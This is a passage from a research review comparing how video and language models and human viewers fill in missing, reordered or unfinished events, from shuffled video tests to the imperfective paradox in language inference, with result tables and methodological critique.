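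A blank video is more like a truncated dive than a shuffled video is, because nothing on the screen contradicts "serve" as the last action, and the right response is to say that the video doesn't settle the question. Several models guessed from the script even when one of the options allowed them to decline. However, the options name the cooking steps, so the test gives the model much of the script, whereas a captioning model has to come up with the splash on its own.

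Sethuraman and colleagues acknowledge that edits like these isolate particular weaknesses and don't fully reflect how people use the models. By themselves, scores on shuffled videos also don't show whether the shuffling changed a model's answer. A tester can check this by giving the model the same video before and after shuffling, as Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) did in *What Happens When* with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, all from 2024.

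The researchers used 534 samples from the video dataset MECD and 296 from another, HiREST. Each video contained three to six events. The model received a jumbled list of event descriptions and had to arrange them in the order the video showed. The researchers first removed wording that could have revealed the order, such as "then" and "that man". One video shows someone arranging stones around pine needles, lighting the needles and looking at the ashes. GPT-4o put these events in the right order. When the researchers swapped the first and last events in the video, so that the ashes came before the fire, it gave the same answer.

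Their bias ratio measures how often this happens:

bias ratio = N(same answer both times, right at first, wrong after shuffling) ÷ N(right at first, wrong after shuffling)

N is the number of videos that meet the description in brackets. A ratio of 100% would mean that every answer the shuffling made wrong was the old answer repeated.

| Model | Dataset | Correct, original order | Correct, shuffled order | Bias ratio |
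|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MECD | 37.6% | 1.8% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | MECD | 32.6% | 2.6% | 93.2% |
| GPT-4o | MECD | 40.8% | 2.1% | 80.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | HiREST | 26.7% | 2.7% | 78.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | HiREST | 25.3% | 2.7% | 90.7% |
| GPT-4o | HiREST | 35.8% | 1.7% | 83.5% |

The ratio covers only the videos that a model got right at first, which is always less than half of them, so GPT-4o's 80.0% is a little under a third of all the MECD videos. The table doesn't show whether the script influenced the models on the videos they got wrong at first. The models were often wrong even when the script and the footage agreed, so knowing the usual order did not make the task easy.

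The models might fall back on the script just because they are bad at following order. Ahn and colleagues' VECTOR benchmark tests whether models can follow order in sequences of unrelated clips, such as someone swimming and then someone eating spaghetti, where a script can't be used to guess the order. With four clips, GPT-4o gave the complete order correctly 80.0% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 78.0%, compared with 85% for people. With eight clips, GPT-4o fell to 51.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro to 59.3%, while people scored 80%.

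So both models could follow a short sequence when no familiar procedure suggested a different one. The comparison isn't exact, because clips of swimming and spaghetti are easier to tell apart than two steps in the same kitchen. The simpler explanation may be enough for smaller models. LLaVA-OneVision-7B, an open model, correctly ordered four unrelated clips 23.0% of the time and eight clips 0.3% of the time.

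General video benchmarks can fail to reveal this weakness. When Ahn and colleagues scrambled the video frames in eight older benchmarks, two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision kept between 83% and 104% of their original accuracy. A good score on these benchmarks is therefore little evidence that a model uses the order of the frames.

A reordered video still shows every step. A model that names serving as the last action has misplaced an event that was in the video, whereas a model that reports the splash has added one that wasn't. The shuffled videos therefore show that scripts can override the order shown in the footage, but not how readily scripts lead a model to add an event that the footage leaves out.

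### Events from another video

In *NOAH*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach, inserting clips from other videos into 1,000 videos that each had at least four separate events. Each clip's content was similar, moderately similar or dissimilar to the original video's, and the clip went at the start, in the middle or at the end. The nine combinations gave 9,000 composite videos.

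If models try to make a coherent story out of the edited video, they can invent something that connects the events or leave out an event that doesn't fit. In one of the paper's examples, BLIP-3-Video described a transition between two events in a resort commercial, but that transition was not in the video. For a vacuum cleaner commercial, the same model left out a shot of a noise meter. An invented link between two unrelated clips is especially clear evidence of fabrication, because the link did not happen even off screen.

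For each caption, a language model listed the events and compared them with human annotations that another model had expanded. The main measures are

invention rate = average over captions of (unsupported events ÷ all events in the caption)

omission rate = average over captions of (original events missed ÷ all original events)

with a separate omission rate for the inserted event. An event counts as unsupported if it adds a new action or participant or contradicts the annotations, so the invention rate includes plain misdescriptions as well as made-up links.

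Lee and colleagues also wrote 306 events that would fit the story but did not happen, and asked yes/no questions about them. To get credit, a model had to accept a real event and reject the false one. These are results for six of the 15 models, in percentages:

| Model | Invention rate | Original events missed | Inserted events missed | Real event accepted and false one rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
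| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.7 | 15.3 | 19.1 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.6 | 26.3 | 40.1 | 47.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22.3 | 37.3 | 35.1 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 24.7 | 39.3 | 34.4 | 79.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 27.8 | 48.3 | 43.8 | 38.7 |
| Video-LLaVA-7B | 52.4 | 78.2 | 85.9 | 27.6 |

The two Qwen models differ mainly in size. The larger one is much better at rejecting a plausible false event when a question names it, but its captions contain slightly more unsupported events. Tarsier2 had the reverse problem with the cut sports clips.

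The exact rates depend on the judge. GPT-4o produced the caption scores in the table. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, the larger Qwen model's invention rate is 18.3% instead of 24.7%, but the two judges rank the models in much the same way.

Lee and colleagues conclude that models make these errors because they tend towards coherent stories, but their controlled comparison supports this only weakly. They gave three models eight frames of an original video, then the same eight frames plus one from the inserted clip. The invention rate rose from 48.3% to 52.3% for Video-LLaVA, from 46.3% to 47.9% for LLaVA-NeXT-Video and from 24.9% to 26.6% for LLaVA-OneVision. The models produced most of the unsupported events even without the inserted frame, and an extra frame also gives a model more to misdescribe.

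The comparison for missed clips has a bigger problem, because Video-LLaVA was given eight frames of the inserted clip when it was shown alone but only one when it was part of the composite. The model missed the event 80.8% of the time in the first case and 90.7% in the second. The missing frames could explain this difference even if the model has no preference for a coherent story.

The clip's position affected some models. Video-LLaVA invented more and missed more of the original events when the clip came at the end, while LLaVA-OneVision was more sensitive to similarity and did worse when the clip resembled the video around it. The clips at the end don't test how models describe a missing ending, because Lee and colleagues placed them after the last frame of the original video, which still showed the original outcome if there was one.

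Sampling more frames generally reduced invention. mPLUG-Owl3's rate fell from 36.7% with 8 frames to 21.5% with 64. LLaVA-NeXT-Video's rate fell from 43.1% with 8 frames to 34.4% with 32, then rose slightly to 36.7% with 64. The true effect may be larger, because the judge compares a caption with the events of the whole video, so a lucky guess about an event between two sampled frames counts as a correct description.

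In Chen and colleagues' test with absent actions, more frames made Qwen3-VL more likely to affirm an action that wasn't in the video. The two results are compatible because extra frames from a composite video can show events that a model would otherwise have to guess. A truncated clip has no frames of the ending, so denser sampling can only show more of the build-up.

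## How people remember interrupted events

People also add endings to videos that stop too soon, at least when they describe them from memory. In *False Memories for Ending of Events*, Raykov, Varga and Bird (2023) showed people short clips, some of which stopped just before an action finished. One clip of a baseball game ended before the batter hit the ball. When people described the clips a week later, they often included an ending they had never seen. Raykov and colleagues call this event extension.

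This error resembles a caption that reports a splash when the video of the dive ends before the diver reaches the water. But people in these experiments could no longer see the clip, while a model still has the frames available as it writes.

### Endings that people add

In the first experiment, 87 students each watched 24 clips from films and television. Half the clips showed the end of the action, and the other half stopped about six and a half seconds earlier. A week later, the students saw the first few seconds of each clip as a reminder and wrote down what happened, paying particular attention to the ending. One of the researchers then marked every description that added a plausible continuation. For example, if a clip stopped after a boy jumped onto ice, a description in which he fell into the water counted as an error.

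The table gives the share of descriptions with an added ending, counting only clips that people remembered something about.

| Experiment | When people described the clips | Clips cut before the action finished | Comparison clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A week later | 42.5% | 8.2% |
| 2 | A week later | 36.4% | 7.6% |
| 4 | A week later | 26.1% | 7.3% |
| 5a | Same session | 12.4% | 2.1% |
| 5b | Same session | 8.4% | 0.3% |

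In the first experiment, the students also rated how confidently they could predict the next few seconds of each clip. That question might have led them to imagine an ending and later mistake it for something they saw. The second experiment omitted the question, and the gap between cut and complete clips was almost the same.

The cut clips in these two experiments were also shorter than the complete ones, so the fourth experiment used new clips of equal length. In one, a man unlocks his bicycle and the clip stops as he is about to put on his helmet. The comparison version starts a little later, shows him putting the helmet on, and runs about two seconds into a new scene in which he wipes his forehead. People again added endings more often to the cut version. They also tended to forget the new scene. Their descriptions left out the last action for 66.0% of the clips that ran into a new scene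 and 48.8% of the cut clips. People seem to remember a clip as ending at a natural stopping point, even when it really ended before or after that point.

In the fifth experiment, new groups of people watched the clips from the second and fourth experiments and described them in the same session. A week's delay roughly tripled the share of cut clips with an added ending, but some people added endings even in the same session. This test still relied on memory, because people described the clips only after watching all 24, which takes about a quarter of an hour.

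Raykov and colleagues consider two explanations for the errors. People may imagine an ending when the clip stops and later confuse it with what they saw, or they may make up the ending while trying to recall the clip. If all the errors arose during recall, a week's delay should widen the gap in errors between cut and complete clips. With the film and television clips, the delay raised errors by a similar proportion for both kinds. The gap did widen with the newer clips, but that result is hard to interpret because the comparison clips had almost no errors in the same-session test. The experiments leave both explanations open.

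### The test on which the effect disappeared

In the third experiment, 56 students watched the clips and, a week later, got longer versions that continued past the original ending. They could replay these as often as they liked. Instead of describing anything, they moved a slider to where they thought the original clip had stopped.

If viewers had stored a false ending as part of the clip, they should have placed the stopping point too late. On average, they placed it 0.6 seconds too early for the cut clips and 1.5 seconds too early for the complete ones. Raykov and colleagues then counted only the late answers, which they found for 31% of cut clips and 22% of complete clips. This is weak evidence that people remembered seeing the ending, because the researchers had not planned the analysis and counted any answer that was late by more than 1% of the clip's length, about a third of a second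 for a typical clip.

The slider test suggests that people can often tell where a clip stopped when they see the footage again. They might still have stored an imagined ending, but rejected the real continuation because it looked too different from the one they imagined.

### A missing moment in the middle

In an older line of research, researchers cut a moment from the middle of an event and keep what comes after it. In *Event completion* (Strickland and Keil, 2011), 58 people watched videos of about 30 seconds that showed actions such as kicking a ball. In half of the videos each person saw, the researchers had cut about a third of a second, which removed the moment when the foot meets the ball or the equivalent moment in the other actions.

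Each viewer saw one of three continuations. The first showed the ball in flight, which implies that someone kicked it. The second showed something irrelevant from the same scene, such as a person walking. The third showed the same footage as the first, but with the segments in reverse order. The viewers then looked at still pictures and said whether each one had appeared in the video.

When the video left out the contact but showed the ball in flight, people wrongly said they had seen the contact picture 74% of the time. The figure was 51% with the irrelevant footage and 47% with the reordered segments. In a second experiment with new videos, the figures were 55%, 28% and 27%. Strickland and Keil say viewers made the error only when the later footage implied a contact. Their numbers support a weaker claim, that such footage made the error more common, since about half of the answers in the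 first experiment were wrong even without it.

The experiment also included pictures with small changes, such as different clothing, that had not appeared in any version. People accepted these about equally often in all three groups, so seeing the ball in flight didn't just make people readier to say "yes" to everything. Even when the contact picture came first in the series, about a second after the video ended, people who had seen the ball in flight wrongly accepted it about four times in five.

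### Inferring backwards

Viewers could fill such a gap in two ways. They might predict the kick from the run-up, or they might see the ball in flight and infer that someone must have kicked it. Psychologists call the second process backward inference. For example, a viewer who sees pieces of onion go into a pan infers that someone chopped the onion.

In *Filling the gap despite full attention*, Papenmeier, Brockhoff and Huff (2019) showed viewers clips from a professional football match. They told viewers in advance that half of the clips lacked the moment of contact with the ball, and asked them to detect whether it was there. The cut removed only four frames, or 160 milliseconds. In the first experiment, viewers more often reported a missing contact as present when the clip continued with the ball in flight than when it continued with something unrelated. This happened both when they pressed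 a key while watching and when they answered after the clip.

The second experiment replaced the continuation with a blank white screen in half of the trials. A blank screen doesn't contradict a prediction made from the run-up, so the prediction should persist, but viewers have nothing from which to make a backward inference. Among viewers who saw the ball in flight in the other trials, the white screen greatly improved detection of missing contacts, but it made no difference for those who otherwise saw unrelated footage. Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that the extra false reports come from backward inference.

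Of these tests, the white screen is the most like a truncated clip, because the viewer sees the build-up and then nothing. But 160 milliseconds is far shorter than the end of a dive. The warning may also have made viewers less inclined to predict, as Papenmeier and colleagues acknowledge, and they don't claim that people never fill gaps by predicting.

Candan Şimşek, Aydın and Huff (*How does it end?*, 2024) studied longer activities, such as cleaning a room. They reasoned that people would fill in the most after seeing the beginnings of actions if they fill gaps by predicting, and after seeing the ends if they infer backwards. They report that people filled in the most after seeing the ends, which again favours backward inference.

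### Which part of the later footage matters

Brockhoff, Huff and colleagues (2016) found in *Seeing the unseen?* that elite football referees, players and novices all filled gaps in events, and that expertise didn't change the effect. This is evidence against the idea that people fill gaps from scripts, because they should then do it most for events they know well.

Kominsky, Baker and colleagues (2020), in *Causality and continuity close the gaps in event representations*, animated events that viewers had never seen before, such as a bar striking a ball in an invented machine. When the next shot showed the ball flying on and knocking something over, people falsely recognised the moment that had been left out 71.3% of the time. They did so 38.2% of the time when the next shot showed something unrelated and no ball. So people can fill in an event without a script for it, although these viewers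 did know in general that things move when hit.

Kominsky and colleagues' second experiment tested the ball and its effects separately. Showing the ball in the second half raised false recognition from 37.9% to 64.9%, whether or not the ball knocked anything over. Showing an object fall over without showing the ball had no such effect. The third experiment used films of real actions. Changing a dart into a ball of paper halfway through made no detectable difference, but skipping the object about a second ahead on its path lowered false recognition from 77.9% to 67.5%. The researchers conclude that viewers rely mainly on whether an object's path looks continuous.

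Boger and Strickland (2025), in *Object persistence explains event completion*, argue that event completion doesn't require even a continuous path. They propose that seeing an object creates a mental record that lasts through the event, so people remember the object in parts where it was missing. They made two-second animations in which a football starts on a pitch and then approaches a goal, and removed the ball from one or both halves. Viewers then chose which of two frames they had seen, one with the ball and one without.

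The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people wrongly chose the frame with the object when it had appeared in the other half of the video than when it had not appeared at all.

| Version of the video or test | Object missing from first half | Object missing from second half |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shot at goal | 12.5 | 18.1 |
| No players | 22.5 | 35.0 |
| Ball jumps from place to place | 26.3 | 23.8 |
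| Video plays backwards | 25.0 | 23.8 |
| Monkey's head instead of a ball | 32.5 | 21.3 |
| Wall blocks the ball | 28.2 | 19.2 |
| The two halves show different places | 28.4 | 24.3 |
| Wrong frame shows an object that was not in the video | 3.0 | 1.8 |

Only the last version eliminated the effect, and Boger and Strickland take this as evidence that the persistence of the object explains it. A simpler reading is that someone who has watched a video of a football can reject a frame with a monkey's head simply because they never saw a monkey's head in the video.

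The task also differs from the earlier ones because people judge whether an object was in a frame, whereas Strickland and Keil asked whether people had seen a foot meet a ball. The ball is already there before the kick, so remembering it is not enough to produce a memory of the contact. Persistence could well explain some of the false reports without explaining the added effect of the ball's flight.

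One result complicates the case for backward inference. Across the first seven experiments, people filled in a missing object about as often in the second half of a video as in the first. They can evidently carry an object forward into footage where it doesn't appear, although these videos continued to the goal instead of stopping before it.

### The missing-contact test on video models

Chakraborty and colleagues adapted Strickland and Keil's experiment to video models. They hand-picked 20 videos from Charades, each with a clear moment of contact or release, such as a shoe leaving a foot, and later footage that implied this moment had happened. They made six versions of each video: the moment was either shown or removed, and the rest of the clip showed the real continuation, an unrelated segment or shuffled segments.

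The models received a clip and a single frame of the contact, and had to answer "yes" or "no" to the question "Did this frame appear in the video?" Each model got ten of the videos with the contact and the other ten without it, all in three versions, for a total of 60 clips.

The ten models scored between 50% and 60%, and guessing would score 50% on average. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had the highest score, closely followed by Kimi-K2.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3-78B got exactly 50%. With 60 clips, even a score of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 71%, so none of the models clearly did better than guessing.

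Accuracy alone doesn't reveal whether a model is bad at recognising the frame or just inclined to say "yes". Two measures from signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes/no tests, separate these:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of "yes" answers when the frame was in the clip, and F is the share when it wasn't. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means people were better at telling frames that were in the clip from frames that weren't, and a negative c means they leaned towards answering "yes".

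The last row of the table applies the same formulas to the average results of Strickland and Keil's second experiment, giving the three kinds of continuation equal weight.

| | "Yes" when the contact was there | "Yes" when it was removed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% | 67% | 0.5 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57% | 37% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| People | 85% | 37% | 1.4 | −0.4 |

Gemini and Qwen were equally good at telling the missing frame from frames that were there, but Gemini answered "yes" more often. It therefore wrongly accepted the missing frame far more often than Qwen, and correctly accepted more of the frames that were there. People did better from memory than either model did with the frames available. However, the people and the models were shown different videos, and Chakraborty and colleagues make no claims about how the two compare.

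The distinctive human result is that people make more errors when later footage implies the contact. Chakraborty and colleagues found this pattern only partly in Gemini and not at all in Qwen, which made fewer errors on average with the real continuation than with an unrelated one. They repeated the test three times for these two models and claim no statistical significance for either result. The test uses ten clips without the contact for each kind of continuation, so one answer changes a model's error rate by ten percentage points, and the test could easily miss an effect as large as the human one.

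They also left out Strickland and Keil's slightly altered pictures, reasoning that these were meant to distract people. But those pictures also showed that viewers weren't just saying "yes" to anything similar. Without them, we can't tell whether Gemini filled in the missing moment of contact or would have accepted almost any frame from the same room.

Frame sampling could cause errors in the other direction. If the contact fell between two sampled frames, the model never received it, and "no" is the right answer for the frames it did receive. This might explain some of the 43% of contact frames that Qwen failed to recognise. Either way, Qwen is so unreliable when the contact is shown that its answers give little evidence about whether it fills in a missing contact.

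### Similar errors, different causes

People and models both add endings when they describe cut clips, but forgetting over time can't explain the models' mistake. People added endings most often after a week, when they had forgotten much of what they saw, and placed the stopping point fairly accurately once they had the footage again. A model captioning a truncated dive is more like the people with the slider, because it still has the frames, yet it may report the splash. The model may lose or ignore visual information while processing the clip, but that would be a different fault.

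People make some of these errors without a delay. While still watching, viewers reported seeing kicks that the video had left out. But those extra errors depended on later footage, which a truncated clip lacks, so they are a better comparison for videos with a step removed from the middle.

Predictability may also affect people and models differently. Raykov and colleagues found that people did not add more endings to clips when they felt surer of what came next, whereas Qwen3-VL made more errors in the household test when the missing action was one that more often follows the action shown. The comparison is loose because the first study measured people's confidence and the second measured how often actions follow each other.

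People and models may still be similar in a broader sense, since both may fall back on expectations of how such events usually go when the evidence leaves something open. But that account is too general to predict which remedy will work. Replaying a clip helped people find where it stopped, but it may not help a model that already has all the frames.

When the gap is in the middle, Papenmeier and colleagues doubt that replays would be enough even for people, because a referee could make the same backward inference on every viewing. They suggest covering the aftermath with a white screen. Researchers could run a similar test on a video model by removing the footage after the gap. If the model then reported fewer missing contacts, it had probably been inferring them from what came next, whereas if it reported just as many, the likelier cause would be the build-up or a tendency to answer "yes".

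## Text that describes an unfinished action

When a model describes an ending that was cut from a clip, it may have failed to recognise what the frames show. The sentence "The carpenter was building a gazebo" also stops partway through an action, like the dive clip that ends in mid-air. If a model concludes from this text that the carpenter built a gazebo, poor vision can't be the reason.

### The imperfective paradox

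If a boy was running in the park, then he ran in the park. But if a carpenter was building a gazebo, it doesn't follow that he built one, because he may have given up or run out of wood. Linguists call this contrast the imperfective paradox. "Build a gazebo" is a telic verb phrase, which means that the action is complete only when it reaches a built-in endpoint. "Run in the park" is atelic, since any stretch of running counts as running. The verb alone doesn't determine whether a phrase is telic, because "run to the park" is telic.

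The contrast is a puzzle because the most obvious rule for the progressive (the "was building" form) gets it wrong. In a survey of the problem, Zucchi states a simple version of that rule alongside one for the past tense:

PROG φ is true at an interval t if and only if φ is true at an interval t′ that includes t

PAST φ is true at an interval t if and only if φ is true at an interval t′ that precedes t

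Let φ be "Mozart finish the Requiem". By the first rule, "Mozart was finishing the Requiem" is true only if he finished it over some longer interval. By the second, "Mozart finished the Requiem" is then true at any later time. But Mozart died with the work incomplete.

The best-known solution comes from Dowty (1977), in *Toward a semantic analysis of verb aspect and the English 'imperfective' progressive*, and from a book he published two years later. It uses inertia worlds, which are possible worlds that match the real one up to the moment in question and then continue without anything unexpected. As Portner (1998), in *The progressive in modal semantics*, explains, the progressive then makes a claim about what happens in all of these worlds:

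PROG φ is true at interval I in world w if and only if there is a longer interval I′, which contains I and continues past it, such that φ is true at I′ in every inertia world for I and w

The real world need not be one of the inertia worlds. If a storm destroys the unfinished gazebo, "the carpenter was building a gazebo" is still true, because he would have finished it if nothing had interrupted him.

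This account also suggests why it is tempting to infer that the action was finished. If the carpenter was building a gazebo, the work would have led to one had it continued undisturbed, and the mistake is to assume that nothing interrupted it. The description doesn't imply that completion was likely. People often abandon novels, and it is still true that they were writing them. A script prior reflects what usually happens, so it could be weak for writing a novel and strong for making a sandwich, although the grammar is the same.

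Other verb forms change how much of an event a reader can infer. Kober, Bijl de Vroe and Steedman (2019), in *Temporal and Aspectual Entailment*, point out that a reader can infer that Elizabeth is in Meryton now from "Elizabeth has gone to Meryton", but not from "Elizabeth is going to Meryton".

### Four hundred short inferences

*The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (Ma and Miyao, 2026) introduces ImperfectiveNLI, a dataset that tests whether models draw this contrast. For each item, the model must label a hypothesis true, false or unknown given a premise. Each of 100 telic and 100 atelic verbs appears once in a premise that leaves the action open and once in a premise that interrupts it, for 400 items in total.

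| Condition | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telic, open | The carpenter was building a gazebo. | The carpenter built a gazebo. | Unknown |
| Telic, interrupted | As above, with a storm then wrecking the still roofless frame | The carpenter built a gazebo. | False |
| Atelic, open | The athletes were running on the track. | The athletes ran on the track. | True |
| Atelic, interrupted | As above, "but it started to hail" | The athletes ran on the track. | True |

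The main measure is the rate of false completion, which Ma and Miyao call the teleological bias rate:

false completion rate = number of telic items answered "True" ÷ number of telic items

They calculate it separately for the open and the interrupted items. They tested seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Even the basic prompt told the model to act as a strict logician, to use only the text and to make no common-sense assumptions. (They also tried prompts designed to reduce false completion, which often made models reject valid inferences about running as well.) These are the results with the basic prompt, in percentages:

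| Model | False completion, open | False completion, interrupted | Correct ("False"), interrupted telic | Correct ("True"), open atelic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 100 | 47 | 4 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98 | 51 | 47 | 98 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 98 | 57 | 35 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 46 | 37 | 100 |
| GLM-4-9B | 97 | 75 | 14 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94 | 50 | 3 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53 | 55 | 20 | 97 |

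Six of the seven models almost always inferred that an action was completed when the text didn't say whether it was. They also correctly accepted almost every inference about the atelic verbs. A model that applied the rule "if someone was doing it, they did it" to every verb would get nearly the same scores.

Ma and Miyao suggest that the models use such a shortcut, but that fits poorly with their broader claim that models assume goal-directed actions succeed. In the open items, six models treated actions with and without a goal almost identically. The hypothesis also repeats nearly every word of the premise, so models could produce the same result by accepting familiar wording. A hypothesis such as "There was a finished gazebo" would help separate the two explanations.

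Errors on the interrupted items are harder to excuse, because the text describes the work failing. Models still inferred completion in 46% to 75% of these items. The interruption lowered false completion by 22 to 53 percentage points for six of the models, so Ma and Miyao are only partly right to describe the bias as overriding the text. Only Qwen2.5 did no better with the interruption than without it.

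Accuracy on these items exaggerates the problem. Gemma gave the expected answer, "False", only 3% of the time, but it answered "True" only half the time, so it must have answered "Unknown" to most of the rest. "Unknown" is defensible, since the carpenter could have started again after the storm, and it doesn't claim an ending that the text doesn't support.

The models did answer "True" far more often for interrupted atelic items (85% to 98%) than for interrupted telic ones. This might show some grasp of endpoints, but the interruptions also differ. The storm stops the gazebo from getting a roof, while the hail gives no reason to think the athletes never ran.

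### Larger models and different verbs

Ma and Miyao also tested five sizes of Qwen2.5:

| Parameters | False completion, open | Correct ("False"), interrupted telic | Correct ("True"), open atelic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 100% | 21% | 100% |
| 7 billion | 53% | 20% | 97% |
| 14 billion | 61% | 24% | 98% |
| 32 billion | 9% | 53% | 92% |
| 72 billion | 16% | 43% | 97% |

The 14-billion model did worse than the 7-billion one, and the largest did worse than the second largest, although Ma and Miyao call the relationship monotonic. Each rate comes from 100 items, so these small reversals could be chance, but the drop from 61% to 9% is too large for that. The two largest models seldom inferred completion in the open items and still accepted nearly all valid inferences about atelic verbs, so they had not just become more reluctant to say "True". Ma and Miyao describe this as an ability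 that emerges at a certain size, but five models from one family are too few to locate a threshold.

Size helped less when the text described a failure. The 72-billion model gave the expected answer for fewer than half of the interrupted items.

Ma and Miyao sorted the telic verbs into four classes to find out whether some actions are harder than others. On the open items, the rate of false completion, averaged over the seven models, was 93% for changes of state (such as "melt"), 91% for consumption, 90% for creation (such as "build") and 84% for motion to a goal (such as "cross"). These results don't support their argument that verbs of creation produce an especially strong bias because success brings a new object into existence.

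The interrupted items fit their argument better. Accuracy averaged 18% for creation verbs and 46% for motion verbs. But there are only eight motion verbs, so each is worth 12.5 points of a model's score, and they include "catch" and "locate", which are odd examples of motion to a goal. The difference between classes is statistically significant, but the test measures how consistent the difference is across models, not whether eight other motion verbs would be just as easy. Each verb also has its own interruption, and some may make the failure clearer than others.

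### Is the distinction encoded but overridden?

Ma and Miyao conclude that models encode the difference between "was building" and "built", but that a strong expectation of success overrides it when the models answer. If so, a remedy would need to change how models use this information.

The evidence comes from BERT, an older and much smaller model that was not among the seven tested. The paper measured how similar BERT's internal representations of the two forms of each verb were. The median similarity was about 0.78 for motion verbs and 0.75 for creation verbs. If confusion between the forms caused the errors, more similar pairs should have had more false completion, but they had less, with a correlation of −0.93.

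That correlation rests on four points, one for each verb class, and isn't statistically significant (p = 0.07). More importantly, a result from BERT can't show what Llama or Qwen encodes. Almost any language model would also represent "was building" and "built" differently because they are different words, whether or not it represents the gazebo as possibly unfinished.

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, because they examined two of the models in the ImperfectiveNLI test, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that test what information a model's internal activations carry, to tell apart forms such as "drove", "was driving" and "had driven". The best F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.98 for both models.

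The probes scored above 0.90 even on the embedding layer, where the model has converted the words into numbers but not yet processed them in context. A probe can reach most of that score there by detecting "was" and "-ing". Klerings and colleagues also pushed the activations towards a chosen verb form while the models wrote a sentence. This produced the intended form without garbling the text in 66% of cases for Llama and 51% for Qwen, so the models do use this information when they write.

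These results support the first half of Ma and Miyao's claim, but only for the verb form. To infer that the gazebo may be unfinished, the model must also combine the form with the fact that building has an endpoint. No one has shown that these models make this inference and then ignore it. One test would be to push the activations towards "was building" or "built" and see whether the answer about the gazebo changes.

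### What ordinary readers infer

Perhaps the models only answer as people would. Most people who hear that a friend was eating a strawberry will assume the friend finished it. The three native speakers who checked ImperfectiveNLI rated the grammar, fluency and clarity of the sentences but didn't answer the questions. Ma and Miyao acknowledge that people might disagree with the labels, which come from linguistic theory.

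Pruś, Steedman and Lopez (2024), in *Human Temporal Inferences Go Beyond Aspectual Class*, asked 108 native English speakers whether "I was Xing" necessarily means that "I Xed" is also true. Theory predicts "no" for all 30 phrases the researchers classed as telic, but participants leaned towards "yes" for 14 and were split on 12. They leaned strongly towards "no" for only four: writing a novel, finding a parking spot, reaching the summit and returning home. One participant reported considering how likely the person was to complete the action, which is close to how a script prior would work.

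People leaned towards "yes" even though the question included the word "necessarily", so a strict instruction doesn't guarantee strict answers from people either. This makes the near-100% rates for open items less surprising. But people distinguished between a strawberry and a novel, whereas six of Ma and Miyao's models answered "True" to almost everything.

For a follow-up in *World Knowledge Resolves Some Aspectual Ambiguity*, Pruś, Steedman and Lopez (2025) added an interruption to each sentence, such as a bird stealing the strawberry out of the speaker's hand. If people had said "yes" only because they hadn't thought of an interruption, they should now say "no". Answers shifted that way for about half of the accomplishments, which are telic actions that take time, such as peeling an orange.

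Answers to some of the other items, such as the one about writing a novel, could not shift because people already said "no". But people remained split on whether someone who gave up before the last chapter "read a book", and on whether someone who sprained an ankle on the way "walked up a mountain". Both phrases can describe time spent on an activity as well as its completion. Some of the models' "errors" on interrupted items could be loose readings like these, though the one about the gazebo is unlikely to be.

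The same study put the questions to GPT-4, which is older but much stronger than the seven models above. It never answered "yes" for building a house, but did so about 94% of the time for eating a strawberry. Across the 20 accomplishments, "yes" answers averaged 38%, and this fell to 5% when the sentence included an interruption. Nearly all of that 5% came from one phrase, "read a book", for which "yes" answers rose from 0% to 85% with the interruption. The sentences differ from those in ImperfectiveNLI, but GPT-4's answers suggest that inferring success after an explicit failure is mainly a weakness of smaller models.

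A question about the result of an action avoids the ambiguity of "read a book". In *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) gave seven models short stories in which, for example, Lena either ran or was running downstairs. The models judged the phrase "Lena downstairs" or "Lena not downstairs" as true, false, both or impossible to decide. The human scores come from an earlier study.

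| Wording in the story | Phrase | Expected answer | Models correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena ran downstairs | Lena downstairs | True | 88% | 88% |
| Lena ran downstairs | Lena not downstairs | False | 89% | 93% |
| Lena was running downstairs | Lena downstairs | False | 35% | 61% |
| Lena was running downstairs | Lena not downstairs | True | 18% | 71% |

People did not generally infer success here, so the objection doesn't apply to these errors. A habit of answering "True" can't explain them either, because the models usually rejected the statement that Lena was not downstairs. The models were asked for the first understanding that came to mind, so they weren't held to a stricter standard than ordinary reading.

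The scoring is flawed, though, because it doesn't count "Can't Decide" as correct. It should, since on Dowty's account "Lena was running downstairs" leaves both statements open. Giving credit for that answer would change the results little, because the models chose something other than "True" or "False" in only 9% of their responses. When de Langis and colleagues removed the rest of the story, some models improved and others got worse, but accuracy on the unfinished actions stayed low. Larger models were not clearly better, unlike in the Qwen2.5 results.

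Another of their experiments shows that the verb form does influence the models. In one story, Rob washes the dishes, Alisha arranges flowers in a vase, and later there is a loud noise. When asked what caused an event like the noise, the models named the first action about 35% of the time if the story described that action as ongoing and 17% if it described it as finished. Models can therefore use the verb form when judging causes and still be wrong when asked directly about an action's outcome.

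### Outcomes in short stories

A story usually gives more evidence about an outcome than a verb form does. In *CoRE*, Vallurupalli and Ferraro (2025) took five-sentence stories in which a character has a goal and worded each outcome in two ways, such as "Susan was creating a successful business" and "Susan created a successful business". They asked six models whether each statement was true of the story, with "unsure" as an option.

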